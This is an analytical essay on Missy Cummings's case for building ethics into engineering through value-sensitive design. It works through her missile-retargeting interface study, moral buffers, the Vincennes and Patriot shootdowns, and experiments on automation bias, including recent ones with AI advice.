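# Missy Cummings on building ethics into automation through value-sensitive design

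## The 2006 paper and the method it recommends to engineers

In 2006 Mary L. "Missy" Cummings, then an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published "Integrating Ethics in Design through the Value-Sensitive Design Approach" in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. She recommends that engineers and those who teach them treat ethical questions as part of design work, using a method called value-sensitive design. The method comes from research on human-computer interaction and takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Cummings illustrates it with one worked example, the screen from which an operator supervises a military cruise missile.

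Cummings graduated in mathematics from the US Naval Academy in 1988 and served as a naval officer and pilot until 1999. She was one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots. She received her doctorate in systems engineering from the University of Virginia in 2004, according to George Mason University's staff profile, *Mary (Missy) Cummings*. Before MIT, she taught for the Navy at Pennsylvania State University and in the Engineering Fundamentals Division at Virginia Tech, according to TEDMED's *Mary (Missy) Cummings*, so she presumably knew the classroom problem in the 2006 paper firsthand. She later moved to Duke University and is now a professor at George Mason. She has also served as senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, according to a biography from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.

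Explaining her change of career in a 2021 podcast interview for the Carnegie Council, Cummings recalled that her fellow fighter pilots did not want her on the team, and that many people she knew were dying in those years, "all because of bad human-machine interaction". She wanted to study the problem formally, and to move the Department of Defense away from its habit of thinking about the human operator only after it had fielded a system. Her 2006 complaint about ethics is also about timing. She has kept to the theme. In *Q&A*, an interview for *Physics Today*, Duncombe (2026) presents her as a former pilot who wants the designers of autonomous systems to heed aviation's hard lessons.

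The 2006 paper starts from the difficulty many engineering professors have in bringing the required ethics into technical classes and projects. In her abstract, Cummings attributes this to the lack of "a formalized ethics-in-design approach". The requirement came from ABET, the body that accredits engineering degrees in the United States, which required each programme to show that its graduates had certain abilities. In ABET's *Extract from 2002-2003 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs*, item (c) is an ability to design a system, component or process that meets desired needs, and item (f) is "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". The wording doesn't link the two items, so a department could satisfy both by teaching design in the laboratory and ethics in a separate lecture course.

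ABET has since changed its wording. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–2027, require an ability to recognise ethical responsibilities "in engineering situations" and make informed judgments about them. A separate item requires that design consider public health, safety and welfare. These requirements would be hard to meet with a lecture course alone. But the criteria still prescribe no particular course, and ABET's definition of engineering design includes cost, marketability, legal considerations and usability among its example constraints, but not ethics. The gap Cummings described has narrowed, though the criteria don't give professors a procedure to follow.

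### What value-sensitive design asks of a designer

Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, began developing value-sensitive design with colleagues in the 1990s. Cummings cites five of Friedman's publications, among them a 2002 technical report with Peter Kahn and Alan Borning. The three give a full account of the method in a book chapter, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, which defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition includes both morning tea and clean air, but in practice they concentrate on values with ethical weight. They offer designers a table of thirteen that often come up, including privacy, autonomy, informed consent and accountability. They intend the table as a prompt and warn that it is incomplete.

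They also separate ethical values from usability, meaning how easily people can learn a system, operate it and recover from errors. In an example they borrow from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, a computer system catches fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Such a system could score very well in usability tests and still strike people as an unacceptable invasion of privacy.

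Friedman and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system but never use it. In a computerised medical records system, doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers are direct stakeholders. Patients are indirect stakeholders, and designers have often paid too little attention to their privacy. One person can be both, such as a city planner who runs a traffic simulation and also lives in the city. Because almost anyone could be an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

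The method rests on the view that a technology's features make some activities easier and others harder, and that the rest depends on the people who use it. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail, for example, makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard for them to keep anything private. Friedman and colleagues reject both the idea that a device has values built into it once and for all and the idea that society alone decides what a device will do. If they are right, a designer has real influence over ethical outcomes but not full control, so it makes sense both to examine the device and to watch people using it.

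The method accordingly has three parts, which Friedman and colleagues call investigations:

- **Conceptual investigation.** The designers work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake for them, and how to trade one value against another. They also define the values closely enough to assess them. Friedman's group, for example, treats trust as a relationship between people who could harm one another and believe they will not. Other researchers have used the word for a machine that performs as expected. Two teams that skipped this step could both report on "trust" and be measuring different things.
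- **Technical investigation.** The designers examine the technology itself and ask how its properties help or hinder a value. Some office video systems show colleagues a blurred picture and others a sharp one, and that choice settles how much privacy each worker gives up so that the group can see who is in. Technical investigation also covers building new mechanisms to support a value.
- **Empirical investigation.** The designers study people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or measurements of behaviour. They may ask how stakeholders rank competing values, or whether people act as they say they do.

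Friedman and colleagues also advise teams to list the benefits and harms for each group of stakeholders, match these to values, and look for conflicts among the values. Teams should then usually treat a conflict as a constraint on the design, and choose one value over another only as a last resort. Engineers already treat weight, cost and strength this way, which may be part of the method's appeal for someone teaching engineers.

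### Consent to browser cookies

An early project by Friedman's group shows the three parts at work and why the authors want designers to repeat them. The project examined cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. According to a 2000 Federal Trade Commission report cited in the chapter, 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told users so nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll of the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

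The researchers began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. They developed five criteria, drawing on sources such as the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for protecting human research subjects. Someone gives informed consent online only if the site discloses the likely benefits and harms (disclosure), the person understands them (comprehension), nobody coerces or manipulates the choice (voluntariness), the person is capable of choosing (competence), and the person has a clear and continuing opportunity to accept or decline (agreement).

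They then used these criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies over five years from 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for refusing them. Yet in 1999 they still gave no information about the harms or benefits of a particular cookie, and Internet Explorer made users decline third-party cookies one at a time. The default setting, as in 1995, was to accept all cookies without telling the user. The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser, adding a sidebar that showed a coloured entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third parties and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

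The researchers tested their designs on people as they built them, and the results led them to revise their account of informed consent. Users who are constantly asked to consent to trivial things may be numb by the time an important request arrives, and if the requests become a nuisance, users accept or refuse by rote. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Their conceptual analysis had not produced it, and they could hardly have found it without a working design to test.

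Repeating the investigations has a practical benefit, because a team that ran each one once, in order, would have built a browser around an incomplete idea of consent. The example is weaker evidence that the finished browser worked. Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, and they give no figures in the chapter for how many more users understood or controlled their cookies.

### From unnoticed consequences to a method inside design

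Cummings's case for bringing this method into engineering draws on two of her 2006 publications. The first steps of her argument come from *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, an article about software that filters, ranks or recommends options for a person making a decision.

1. Design choices that look purely technical can have ethical consequences, and these "may go unnoticed". Her main example is the choice of how much of a decision to automate.
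2. Overlooking such consequences can kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner whose crew were climbing away from the ship, because the controllers believed it was descending towards them. The display did not show the rate at which a target's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves, in combat.
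3. Designers should therefore look for ethical and social issues as early as possible. Doing so helps them to analyse the whole problem more fully, and it can yield specific guidance for the design.

The remaining steps come from the abstract of "Integrating Ethics in Design".

4. Accredited engineering programmes must produce graduates who understand their ethical responsibility.
5. Many professors cannot easily teach this within technical work, because they have no formal way of joining ethics to design.
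6. Engineers therefore need a method that works inside design, and value-sensitive design can bridge the gap in many engineering disciplines.

The *Vincennes* supports the second step less firmly than it seems to, because a display designer with no interest in ethics would also have put the rate of climb on the screen. Cummings grants that designers could call usability the core problem, but replies that questions of responsibility and accountability underlie it. She may be right, but the accident alone cannot establish this, since better usability would have removed the fault. Nielsen's fraud checker is a better example because no amount of usability testing would remove its fault, and someone has to ask about privacy to see it.

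The fifth step is open to a different doubt, because professors may leave ethics out of technical classes when the timetable is full or when nobody has trained them to teach it. A formal method would not give them more hours, but they could use it in the hours they have. A student who must list the indirect stakeholders of a design project is doing ethics and design in the same exercise, and a teacher can mark the result.

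Cummings (2003) had already given this warning about weapons in a conference paper, *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*. Her case was the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight "with the click of a mouse". She argued that the engineer who designs its screen must understand the social and ethical implications of the design, and she raised the possibility of a "moral buffer", an interface that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do through it. In the abstract she named no procedure for identifying those implications, but she offered one in 2006.

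Friedman and colleagues wrote for people who design information and computational systems, and the three projects in their chapter are the browser, a video "window" for offices without a view, and a simulator for urban planning. Cummings proposed the same method for engineering at large and as a tool for teaching engineering. *About VSD*, a page on the website of Friedman's community, now takes a similarly broad view, describing the method as tied to no specific technology and open to engineers of many kinds.

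Her own example only partly tests how broadly the method applies. A missile operator's screen is still a human-computer interface, the kind of system the method was made for, and an engineer who designs bridges or chemical plants would have to work out alone how to apply it. But the system's purpose is different, and so is the position of the indirect stakeholders, some of whom live where the missile may land. Cummings accordingly cites the Hague conventions, the Nuremberg trial proceedings and books on the morality of war alongside Friedman's papers and two standard models of software development.

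## Responsibility and the laws of war in a missile-control screen

One can reconstruct a conceptual investigation of the missile screen from Friedman's definitions, Cummings's companion articles and the works on war that the 2006 paper cites. It starts with the stakeholders. The direct ones are the operator, who watches the missile and picks its new target, and the commanders, who give orders based on what the screen shows. The indirect ones include everyone near the new target. They have the most to lose, so by Friedman's rule of thumb they should come first, but a design team can't interview them because nobody knows who they are until an operator chooses the target. People near the old target are also indirect stakeholders, since a change of course may save their lives.

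The most obvious value at stake is human life. In 2003 Cummings also named the operator's autonomy and sense of moral responsibility. She warned that a "user-friendly" screen might weaken both, so that people decide faster and without weighing all the consequences.

These values conflict with others the military has good reason to care about. Firing from over 1,000 miles away protects the crew, but Cummings thinks it probably weakens their sense of accountability. Older missiles took months of planning and couldn't change course after launch, so commanders had to deliberate beforehand. When missiles can be retargeted in flight, commanders may have only minutes to decide.

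Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), who applies value-sensitive design to autonomous weapons, describes a similar conflict with rifles. A safety catch built into the trigger protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots, but it also removes the short delay of moving a separate lever, which might have protected the target. A confirmation step on the missile screen would involve the same trade-off, since it gives the operator a moment to reconsider, but the operator's side may lose its chance to strike.

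### What an operator would need to see

Two principles from the laws of war and the just-war tradition are directly relevant to the missile-control screen. Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can therefore still be lawful.

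Lawyers disagree about how the principles apply once a missile is in the air. Michael Schmitt and Matthew King, who write on military law, argue that steering a missile away from civilians continues the original attack rather than beginning a new one. Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic* replies with the case of an operator who fires at a lawful target, learns that a beloved cultural leader is within range, and turns the missile on that person to demoralise the population. The redirection is plainly illegal, although the launch was lawful. Whether or not it counts as a new attack, the operator has to judge the final target separately, because approval at launch doesn't carry over.

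If that is right, the screen would have to support a fresh legal judgment within minutes. To judge discrimination, the operator needs to see what the new target is, why planners consider it military, and how old their information is. A symbol and coordinates are not enough. To judge proportionality, the operator needs to see an estimate of how many civilians are near the new point of impact at that hour, and what the strike should achieve. Combining the two into a single score would be a mistake, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and the commander has to make that judgment.

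The operator also needs a way to abandon the attack. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, but a missile in flight has to come down somewhere. The best place may be an empty car park, which is a civilian object and so an unlawful target. Just Security tentatively suggests that, because international law defines attacks as violence against the adversary, an operator who redirects a missile solely to spare civilians is ending an attack. On this view, retargeting and aborting are legally different acts, even if the operator does both with the same click. A designer could reasonably give them separate commands and mark where a discarded missile would do least harm.

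The Nuremberg tribunal did not accept superior orders as a complete defence. Cummings observes that the users of a weapons screen will be decision makers with authority, not subordinates "just following orders". She fears that they will instead excuse themselves by saying they were only following the computer's recommendation.

### Distance from the victim

This fear underlies her idea of the moral buffer. The psychologist Albert Bandura already had a term, "moral disengagement", for the way people switch off self-censure to do things they would normally condemn. A moral buffer makes such disengagement easier, and Cummings counts both interfaces and automated recommendations as buffers. In her account, physical and emotional distance makes it easier to harm people. Operators may then treat the computer as an authority, or as the one making the decision. Because they share responsibility with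 the computer and their colleagues, each operator feels less responsible, and accountability erodes.

Cummings relies partly on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, for the effect of distance. Grossman holds that resistance to killing falls steadily with range, from hand-to-hand combat through rifles to bombers and artillery. He reports significant refusals among soldiers fighting hand to hand and virtually none among those firing from far away. He also describes "mechanical distance", the buffer that a video screen or thermal sight provides. The pattern is plausible, but Cummings gives no counts for it, and a bomber crew differs from a soldier with a bayonet in more than range, since the crew also works as a team and never has to look at the people it kills.

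Her other evidence is experimental. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of volunteers refused when the learner was in sight, and only 35% when he was out of contact. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the counts for each version of the experiment:

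| Position of the learner | Went to 450 volts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Same room, volunteer holds his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

Her 70% thus comes from the version in which volunteers had to touch the learner. When he was only in the same room, 60% refused. The effect of distance is still large, and it holds up when Haslam and colleagues pool 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers. But hearing the learner cry out through a wall changed the behaviour of about one person in forty. This should discourage a designer who hopes to restore an operator's sense of the victim with a few cues on a screen, though Milgram didn't test anything like video.

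In 2005 and 2006, magazine journalists described physical and emotional fatigue, and tension at home, among Americans who operated armed Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from the other side of the world. These crews could see civilians die because of their actions, or watch a massacre they could not prevent, and then drive home to dinner with their children. Their distress suggests that distance alone does not numb people. One likely explanation is that a drone's cameras show its crew what happens on the ground, whereas a missile operator may see only symbols on a map. If so, what the screen shows matters more than distance, which makes the designer's choices more important.

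However, a pilot may fire without hesitation and suffer for it afterwards. The reports of distress are therefore evidence against the claim that distance detaches people, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it makes killing easier. There is even less evidence about weapons that select their own targets. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes research on their moral and psychological effects on users as sparse.

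Designers can also create emotional distance through style. Cummings's example is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature is a happy cartoon dog. She thinks such a cheerful figure could detach planners from the deaths they are planning. She considers the defence that the dog relieves stress, but answers that making the task more "fun" is the wrong way to do that. She may be right as a matter of taste or respect, but she offers no evidence that the dog changed anyone's decisions. This would be easy to test by giving planners the same task with and without the dog.

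### The computer as an authority

Cummings worries that a moral buffer can form even when the person making a decision is standing next to the person whose life is at stake. Her example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients but isn't necessarily reliable for an individual patient. Its designers recommend using it only for consultation. But if its advice keeps proving accurate, overworked staff may come to follow it by default, and a doctor could then say that the computer made the decision to turn off life support.

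Cummings describes what could happen, but cites no doctor who used APACHE in this way, and a doctor who follows an accurate prediction may simply be making a good decision. The example is still useful because it separates authority from distance, which the missile screen could combine.

Cummings thinks people treat computers as agents partly because automation that acts by itself and gives little feedback can seem to have a will of its own. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight-management systems. The weapons in her article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) are this kind of automation, since they need a person only when their goal changes. In a swarm, people would be even further removed from the decisions.

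The other reason is an interview study by Friedman and Lynette Millett, in which 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The sample is small and narrow, and blaming a computer for its own mistake is quite different from excusing oneself for following its advice.

In one version of Milgram's experiments on authority, the experimenter left the room and told the volunteer to carry on alone, and only 9 of 40 went to the maximum. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland later re-examined the experiments and likewise found that obedience rises when the experimenter is near and falls when the learner is near (Medical Xpress, *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 2024). A missile operator is close to the computer making the recommendation and far from the victim, which on these results is the worst arrangement. But Milgram's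 authority was a scientist giving orders in person, and it is uncertain how much of that power a line of text on a display has.

### Shared responsibility and two shootdowns

People make less effort in groups than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Cummings suggests that a computer may become another member of the group, one that people can hand responsibility to. She therefore proposes that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision. She admits that researchers know little about whether working together through computers also weakens people's sense of moral responsibility.

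One version of Milgram's experiment supports this step better than the figures she quotes. Volunteers only read out the test words while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. An operator who approves a target proposed by software, for a missile launched by a different crew, is in a similar position because they also carry out only a small part of the task.

Cummings also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people flew a simulated aircraft with a computer's help. Those who had to justify their strategies and results were less inclined to rely on the computer when it was wrong, and they performed better overall. This is a good reason to hold operators accountable for their choices, but it doesn't show that interfaces make them feel less accountable.

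Cummings uses two military disasters to show what can follow from poor design. In one, the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and the US defense secretary promised changes to the type of display the ship used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the misread altitude had been decisive. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and had received no answer to his warnings. The chairman still recommended looking at ways to display "ascending" or "descending".

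The admiral who reviewed the captain's conduct may have been inclined to excuse a fellow naval officer. Even so, the *Vincennes* is a poor example of a moral buffer, because the crew believed the aircraft was coming to attack them and were hardly detached from the danger.

The Patriot case fits better. Cummings writes that US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2004, killing three, and that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The year is wrong, as FlightGlobal (2004) dates the incidents to 22 March and 2 April 2003. She cites an Army report for the ten seconds. Bertuccelli's (2004) slides for an MIT course, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, allow a crew 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target, which is consistent with her figure but doesn't confirm it.

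The short time allowed for a veto was only one of the problems. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that batteries were often cut off from information held elsewhere. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

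Hawley (2007) traces the errors back further in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study of how the system's designers had treated its human operators. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operator training never included this information. Crews learned a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, because software engineers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years before.

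This supports Cummings's view that designers share responsibility for what happens at the console. It is weaker support for the moral buffer, because although responsibility had spread across a large organisation before the war began, none of these findings show that the operators felt less responsible for firing. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense". Like the crew of the *Vincennes*, they thought they were the target.

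### The "cubicle warrior"

Cummings is concerned that operators will feel less responsible. According to the 2010 "cubicle warrior" argument, which draws on her work, they may actually be less responsible. A cubicle warrior is a soldier who controls armed robots from behind a computer. The argument is based on the view that people are responsible for an act only if they do it voluntarily and knowingly. If a game-like interface leads operators to see the enemy as less than human, they no longer grasp what they are doing, so they don't act knowingly.

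According to the argument, operators will also lose control. Armed forces may replace camera images with abstract ones to spare crews distress. They may also add an "ethical governor", software that blocks unlawful shots, and operators may leave moral judgment to it. As decisions get faster, operators will have less time to check the computer's output. They would then be monitoring a machine's decisions, and it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for the results.

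The part about knowledge is too generous to operators. Responsibility depends on what people ought to know as well as what they have in mind, and anyone trained to fire missiles ought to know that the symbols may stand for people. Forgetting this looks more like negligence than innocence. The part about control is stronger. If software has combined and discarded information before anything reaches the screen, and the operator has seconds to act, even a conscientious operator can't discover what is missing. Much of the responsibility would then lie with whoever designed the screen and whoever put the operator in front of it. Proponents of the argument want screens that convey the moral reality of a strike without provoking emotions strong enough to impair judgment, and they concede that building one would be difficult.

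## The level of automation in the missile interface, and the experiment behind it

An operator can take responsibility only for a choice the computer leaves open. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, studied which choices the missile interface should leave open. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, they break the retargeting decision into steps, consider how far to automate each one, and test two versions of the interface on students. In the language of value-sensitive design, this is a technical investigation followed by an empirical one, although they don't use those terms.

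### Which missile to divert

The Navy foresaw strikes of up to 128 missiles, and it wanted some to circle overhead until a target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. The operator learns of the target over a data link and has to pick a missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, with only a limited time to redirect it. If the missile already has a planned target, redirecting it means abandoning that target, so the operator also has to weigh the two targets' priorities.

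The operator in this task doesn't make the legal judgment that redirecting a missile may require, or decide whether attacking the new target is sensible. A bad choice could still leave a dangerous launcher intact or waste what Cummings and Guerlain call a "million dollar missile".

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a scale of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. A version that other researchers later modified is used here to describe how much of the choice a computer might take over.

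| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
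| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The Patriot crews who had seconds to veto an engagement were working at level 6. Designers can choose a level for each step of a decision instead of one for the whole system, but they first need to map the steps.

### The decision ladder

Cummings and Guerlain mapped the operator's decisions using the decision ladder, which Jens Rasmussen developed in 1976. Going up the left side, the operator receives an alert, observes the missiles and targets, and identifies the missiles that could be sent. At the top, the operator predicts the consequences of each option and compares them, perhaps repeating this several times. Going down the right side, the operator settles on a missile, works out the procedure, and carries it out. Between these activities, the ladder shows what the operator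 knows, such as the trade-offs between targets.

People sometimes skip steps on the ladder. For example, if a superior orders the use of a particular missile, the operator can go straight to the commands for redirecting it. Automation also creates shortcuts, and a designer can use the ladder to see what the operator will no longer know after taking one.

Ruling out unsuitable missiles is well suited to automation. The computer applies fixed rules about fuel and warheads, a person checking 128 missiles by hand would be overwhelmed, and the operator doesn't lose any knowledge needed later. Cummings and Guerlain therefore recommend automating this step to at least level 7.

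Choosing the best of the remaining missiles is different, because "best" depends on circumstances that change from one strike to the next. They consider automation at level 6 and above unsuitable for this choice. Even if the computer only recommended a missile, the operator could overlook something important, and an operator who only has to approve the computer's choice may not know enough to see that it is wrong.

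Their example is a late report from an intelligence agency that another target will probably appear soon. Suppose a launcher starts transmitting and three missiles can hit it:

| Missile | Time to reach the launcher | Priority of its planned target | Time it can keep circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | Low | 40 minutes |
| B | 9 minutes | Low | 5 minutes |
| C | 8 minutes | High | 15 minutes |

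An algorithm that favours early arrival and the least important planned target will rank missile A first. The operator then hears that a second launcher is likely to appear in half an hour. Only A can stay in the air that long, so the operator should send B now and keep A in reserve, provided the first launcher will still be there in nine minutes. The algorithm's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs don't include the second launcher.

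Cummings and Guerlain say that programmers generally can't build this kind of forecast into an algorithm. That seems too strong, since a designer could let the operator enter a predicted target and have the computer rank the missiles again. But the operator would still have to notice that the report mattered, and the ranking would still not account for other problems, such as a missile whose communications are failing.

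### Sixty-four students and a paper screen

The ladder didn't settle whether to show a recommendation at the top. Cummings and Guerlain tested this with printed mock-ups of a decision matrix, which had a row for each missile and a column for each target. A cell was blank if the missile couldn't be redirected to that target; otherwise, it showed the time left to decide, in brackets. One version also had a circle beside each of three candidates, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. An algorithm set the shading using time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long a missile could loiter.

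The subjects were 70 undergraduates in a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces. They had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on reading the matrix. Six failed, leaving 64. Each remaining student did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. In each trial, the experimenters described a scenario aloud and projected a map, and the student circled a missile on paper while a classmate held a stopwatch.

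For half of the students, the aided trial included intelligence that the algorithm did not account for and that made its top recommendation wrong. The experimenters balanced the order of the trials across the group.

The students decided faster with the recommendations, and the effect was large (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001, partial eta squared = .374). The aid accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision times that remained after allowing for differences between students. Cummings and Guerlain give no average times, so the saving in seconds is unknown. In this analysis, students with a wrong recommendation took no longer than students with a correct one, so if they noticed that it conflicted with the intelligence, this didn't measurably slow them down.

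Accuracy did not differ significantly between aided and unaided trials (p = .222). In the aided trials, participants made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain say these accuracy tests "do not establish cause and effect", but take them as a sign that the aid induces a bias.

They therefore built their next, more realistic prototype with level 7 for finding the candidate missiles and level 1 for choosing among them. The computer would fill in the matrix but recommend nothing. They planned to reconsider adding recommendations after seeing how people made decisions with the new prototype.

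Cummings and Guerlain call the plain matrix level 1 and the matrix with circles level 2, but Cummings elsewhere calls them levels 3 and 4. Levels 3 and 4 fit the scale better, because the plain matrix already helps by ruling out missiles, and a black circle suggests one option. Cummings and Guerlain's own ladder diagram also puts a recommendation of the best three missiles at level 4. Readers who take "level 1" to mean that the computer stays out of the decision will misunderstand the design.

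### How much the experiment can support

The aid was wrong for half the students, so any benefit from good advice could have cancelled out the harm from bad advice in the overall accuracy result. An aid that was wrong one time in twenty might have improved accuracy, so the result doesn't show that recommendations are useless.

The statistics also have a problem. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no results from each person and counts only the people whose result changed. If b students were right only with the aid and c were right only without it, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). The test suits the comparison of aided and unaided trials because every student did both.

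McNemar's test doesn't suit the comparison between right and wrong recommendations, because it needs paired data and each student saw only one kind. The 62 in F(1,62) fits this reading, since it is 64 students minus one for each of two groups. A test for independent groups, such as Fisher's exact test, would have been appropriate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets and AI advice, uses McNemar's test within each of its samples and a test of proportions between them. Whether Cummings and Guerlain's result would hold under a test for independent groups depends on the number of right and wrong answers, which they show only in a bar chart.

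Even with the right test, the comparison would not isolate the bias. Students who received a wrong recommendation also had extra intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder with or without the circles. A better comparison would be with students who were given the same intelligence but no recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain don't report that comparison.

The sample is a lesser worry, since no operators of the new missile existed and the students had at least shown that they could read the matrix. But each student gave only one answer with the aid, which is too little experience to learn to trust or doubt it. To justify paper mock-ups, Cummings and Guerlain cite a study that found paper and computer prototypes about equally good for usability testing. But that study was about websites, and paper in a classroom can't reproduce the pressure of a missile running out of fuel.

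In a follow-up, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested 42 Virginia students handling 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the matrix. They concluded that the matrix was useful, but the study did not settle the matter because it did not test a matrix that made recommendations.

### The studies Cummings relied on

Other researchers had better evidence of automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simple flight-monitoring tasks, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. Its instructions were wrong on six of 100 events, and it gave no alert on another six. The students using it knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.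 They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert, while students without the computer missed 0.18.

Cummings reports that 39 of 40 subjects in this experiment made errors of this kind and "almost always" followed incorrect directives. Nearly all subjects followed at least one incorrect directive, but on average they followed about two in three, and only 23% followed all six.

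She also leaves out that the students with the computer did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses where the computer was right and lost about six where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the computer would have to fail on about one event in five before it did more harm than good.

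In a second experiment in Skitka's report, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed. A confirmation prompt on the missile screen or a second operator might therefore do little to reduce errors.

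The best support for the missile design comes from aviation. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate but worse when it was inaccurate, particularly with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their study compares the two displays directly and includes an unaided group, which would have made the missile experiment clearer.

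The plain missile matrix is close to a status display, but its filter can also fail. If the computer has the wrong fuel figure for a missile, it will leave blank a cell that should contain a number, and the operator has little reason to check. The students in Skitka's experiment missed many events when the computer gave no alert. Cummings and Guerlain focus on the danger of wrong recommendations and say much less about wrong omissions.

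### Automation bias with newer AI

Recent studies confirm that bad AI advice can mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which matters for a missile operator with minutes to act.

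Other experiments have found much bigger effects. A medical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

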